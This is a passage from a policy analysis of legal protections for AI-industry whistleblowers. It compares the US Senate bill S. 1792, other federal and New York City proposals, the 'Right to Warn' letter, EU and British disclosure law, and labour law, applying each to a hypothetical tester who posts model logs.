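Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, on May 15, 2025. Two other Republicans and three Democrats joined him. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work for a frontier developer. It protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation":

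- An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.
- An AI violation is either a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety.

Under S. 1792, an employee could therefore report a serious danger without identifying a broken law or meeting SB 53's requirement to show that the danger threatens more than 50 people. Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of chatbots that contribute to users' psychotic episodes. SB 53 would probably not cover a report about them, but S. 1792 would. A chatbot that recommends dangerous doses is a similar case. Bullock and Arnold expect the word "specific" in S. 1792 to exclude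 highly speculative fears about the future.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from the Act because an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. For example, a lab could argue that it had responded by adding a line telling users to consult a doctor. The burden is lighter than the paper suggests, since the employee needs only a reasonable belief, but she would need one about both the danger and the company's response.

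The U.S. Senate bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect internal reports to a supervisor or to anyone else at the company who the employee reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct. It does not list the press or the public, so it would not protect a public post. A member of Congress who receives a report could make it public by discussing it in a hearing, since the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say there. The employee could not control whether that happened.

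Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in June 2025. In their letter, quoted by Sen. Grassley's office, they argued that insiders' disclosures "gave the public and policymakers the evidence needed to act." However, the bill would not protect an insider who gave that evidence directly to the public.

Under the bill, an employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an arbitration agreement could not keep her out of court. The bill offers no rewards for reporting, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

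Some of the bill's supporters think its protection would come too late. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the ban on waivers helps an employee only after she has spoken. They cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. They would ban employers from imposing such agreements, as the SEC's rule does, and would expressly treat taking back equity as retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would also protect outside evaluators and stop employers from retaliating by withdrawing an employee's visa sponsorship.

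On June 16, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed S. 1792 and its House companion only as introduced. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither the bill nor the amendment was known to have become law by early December.

### Other proposals that rely on officials

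LawAI recommends that any federal law create a hotline or designated office for AI reports, preferably in an agency that already handles sensitive security information. If labs feared for their trade secrets, Congress could protect only reports to that office. Employees would know where to go, and the information would stay confidential. But if the office did nothing, an employee who then went to a newspaper would have no protection.

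The whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan House draft of June 2026, would protect employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law," according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary mentions no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. If a court decided that the draft's preemption of state laws covered SB 53's whistleblower provisions, a California safety researcher who foresaw a catastrophe but couldn't identify a violation would have less protection than she has now.

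Jacob Coxon's public warning in September 2026 led to many more proposals, but few concern employees. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes proposals for a mandatory "kill switch," a pause on advanced AI and a select committee. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and a Senate Democrat's framework on catastrophic risk. None of these plans is known to protect employees who speak publicly.

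In September, the New York City Council began introducing a package of AI bills, Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. The package includes a pilot program of incentives for AI whistleblowers, the first in the nation according to WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI*. Speaker Julie Menin said whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard," according to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

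Reward programs generally pay people for giving information to the government. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC's program had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025. A large reward could matter to an engineer who stands to lose her unvested equity, but it would not stop a lab from firing her for a public post. The US Chamber of Commerce opposes the city's plan. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argues on its behalf that "whistleblower bounty provisions," private lawsuits, and possible criminal penalties would together create substantial litigation risk. The Council was not known to have passed the package by early December.

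### The right to warn

The best-known American proposal to protect public warnings is a request to companies, not a bill. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, six of them anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

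1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. It will let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed."

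The fourth principle goes furthest because it covers confidential information and, as worded, trade secrets. The signers accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until such a process exists, the signers argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, later gave examples in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He imagines an employee named Eve whose company promises to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. If she hears nothing in that time and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can, her actions are consistent with the principle. Ignoring the process and posting a rant containing intellectual property would not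 be.

These principles would bind only companies that adopted them. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to write something similar into S. 1792. Their amendment would protect a public disclosure in any of these circumstances:

- The employee first reported internally or externally, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
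- She reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The amendment would not protect disclosures of classified information. Ganz and Koch wrote it with two others, but in their other 2026 paper they declined to recommend protecting public disclosures, on the grounds that such protection lacked American precedent. However, federal employees already have a right to disclose some dangers to the press. The amendment would give a similar right to employees of private companies, with more conditions.

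### How the EU and Britain protect public disclosure

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect some public disclosures. Under Article 15, an employee may go public if she has reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An employer has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to respond. An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

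She doesn't have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest," such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also go public if she has reason to think that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely, in the particular circumstances, to deal with the breach effectively.

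If the employee meets these conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, the directive protects her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret. If her employer then punishes her, the employer must prove it had another reason. Member states must penalize people who knowingly publish false information.

The directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, including product safety and consumer protection, but not every danger. The AI Act extends the directive to violations of the Act itself from August 2, 2026. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so employees can rely only on those already in force. Member states may protect more disclosures than the directive requires. Ireland, where several AI companies have offices, also protects disclosures about danger to any person's health or safety.

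Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 also protects disclosures that don't involve a breach of law. A worker can disclose information if she reasonably believes that it tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety and that disclosing it is in the public interest. To go to the press or the public, she must also reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally, she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a designated regulator, or have reasonably feared retaliation for doing so. She can skip that step if the problem is "exceptionally serious." A contract can't take these rights away.

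The British rules have no fixed waiting period. An employment tribunal considers who received the disclosure, how serious the problem was and what the employer had done about it. This lets tribunals treat a careful approach to a newspaper differently from a careless post, but a worker can't be sure of the result when she decides to speak. The EU's deadlines are easier to follow but may be too slow for AI, since a lab can release a new model while an employee waits six months for an answer. Much would therefore depend on the exception for imminent danger.

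### Making AI safety a working condition

Labor law offers another way to protect public warnings, because Section 7 does not list permitted recipients. The main obstacle is that it protects employees only when they act to improve their lot as employees. The Board could treat the safety of the systems people build as one of their working conditions, as the dissenters in *Waters of Orchard Park* nearly did for patient care. The Board's current majority is unlikely to do that, and a later Board could reverse such a ruling. Congress could settle the matter by amending Section 7 to cover employees who act together over serious dangers their work creates for the public.

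*Clean Slate for Worker Power*, a 2020 report by Sharon Block and Benjamin Sachs of Harvard Law School, goes further and recommends letting workers bargain over any subject that matters to them and that their employer controls, including the firm's basic direction. A union at a lab could then bargain over how long testing lasts before a release.

The PRO Act, the main Democratic labor bill, would change less for safety researchers. It would allow fines of up to $50,000 per violation and narrow the definition of a supervisor, so the NLRA might cover more research leads, but it would not change the purpose requirement. Congress was not known to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

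All attempts to treat safety as a working condition face Meisburg's objection that the NLRA would become a general whistleblower law without the safeguards such laws normally have. Congress could answer this by limiting the change to serious dangers. It would also have to decide whether the disloyalty doctrine still applies, since otherwise a lab could argue that a warning had a protected purpose but was still disloyal because of its effect on customers.

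### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Publishing a trade secret destroys it, even if a court later decides the employee was wrong to publish. LawAI argues that developers would have less reason to invest in research if competitors could soon obtain the results. A confidential report preserves the secret and still lets officials investigate, so a lab could reasonably question whether the public needs to see its records.

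The best answer is to protect the disclosure of only some confidential information. Saunders distinguishes information that would help a competitor copy a system from other things a company keeps private, such as internal discussions about whether a model is safe. A statute could protect the public disclosure of test results and ignored warnings but exclude model weights, source code and training methods. This would be narrower than EU law, but it would cover most of what the public needs to know. Some cases would still be unclear, because a single log can contain both a dangerous reply and a valuable internal instruction.

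Security is a more serious objection, particularly for the dangers that worry safety researchers most. An employee who published proof that a model could help design a biological weapon might help someone build one. Officials can study that evidence in secret, but once it is on the internet, nobody can recall it.

But an employee can usually say that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it. Security researchers often do this with software flaws, giving the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix the flaw before they publish the details. A law could refuse to protect anyone who needlessly published instructions that would help an attacker. The amendment by Gitau and colleagues excludes classified information but has no such rule, and it would be stronger with one.

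### False alarms and internal channels

Employees can also be honestly mistaken. An engineer may see an alarming test result without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem. If she publishes the result, patients may stop using a tool that was helping them, and they may not return even if the lab proves her wrong. Predictions about future models are even harder to check. Solender quotes a senior House Democrat who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

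A law can reduce this risk by requiring more of people who go public than of people who report to officials, as Britain's does. Companies can also answer a public claim with their own evidence, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they disputed Shane Jones's claim that an image generator's safeguards could be bypassed. Honest mistakes would still harm companies, but so can mistakes in protected reports to regulators, which can start an expensive investigation. A regulator, however, can check a claim before the company's customers hear it.

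Employers also worry that staff would bypass internal channels and managers would first learn of problems from the news. A lab that feared leaks might share its test results with fewer employees, leaving fewer able to notice a danger. This is perhaps the best argument against a general right to go public, because such a right could make the lab less safe even if every disclosure were accurate.

This objection is much weaker against laws that require employees to report internally first. Most insiders are willing to do that. The SEC's annual reports have found that most of the insiders who won rewards had first raised their concerns internally, although the program didn't require it. An employer that knows an unanswered report may become public also has a reason to answer it. Gitau and colleagues add that protecting public warnings could spare companies some burdensome risk regulation.

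Their exception for futility may be too broad, though. If the distrust of government that lab employees expressed in AIWI's survey were enough to make reporting futile, hardly anyone would have to report before going public. The EU avoids this problem by requiring a reason specific to the case.

### The tester's post under each proposal

In Version A, the tester posts her logs on social media by herself, without first reporting the problem to anyone. The results below cover only whether the lab could punish her for the post.

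| Proposal or law | Would it protect the post? |
|---|---|
| S. 1792 as introduced | No, because the public is not a listed recipient |
| LawAI's design | No, because it protects reports to officials |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not, because she knows of no violation |
| New York City's incentive program | Probably not, because a reward for information is not protection from dismissal |
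| Right to Warn, fourth principle | Only if her lab had adopted it and had no adequate anonymous process |
| Gitau and colleagues' amendment | Probably, if she reasonably believed patients were in imminent danger |
| EU directive | Perhaps, if she had reason to suspect a breach of EU law; Irish law would not require one |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Uncertain, because a tribunal could find it unreasonable to post first |
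| AI safety as a working condition | No, because she acted alone |

Her best argument is that the danger is immediate, because the model is public and a patient could follow its advice today. Her case would be weaker if the lab had withdrawn the model or blocked such answers before she posted.

Even under the amendment to S. 1792, the lab could argue that she lost protection by revealing trade secrets in the logs, because the bill protects only a "lawful act." The ban on waivers should stop the lab from relying on her confidentiality agreement alone, but trade secret law applies without any agreement. Unless Congress added an immunity for necessary public disclosures, as the EU has done, she would have to publish only the model's replies.

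Under most of the rules that allow public disclosure, she would have a much stronger claim to protection if she first reported to the lab and a regulator, kept proof of the dates, and posted the replies only if neither acted. S. 1792 as introduced would protect her reports but still not the post.
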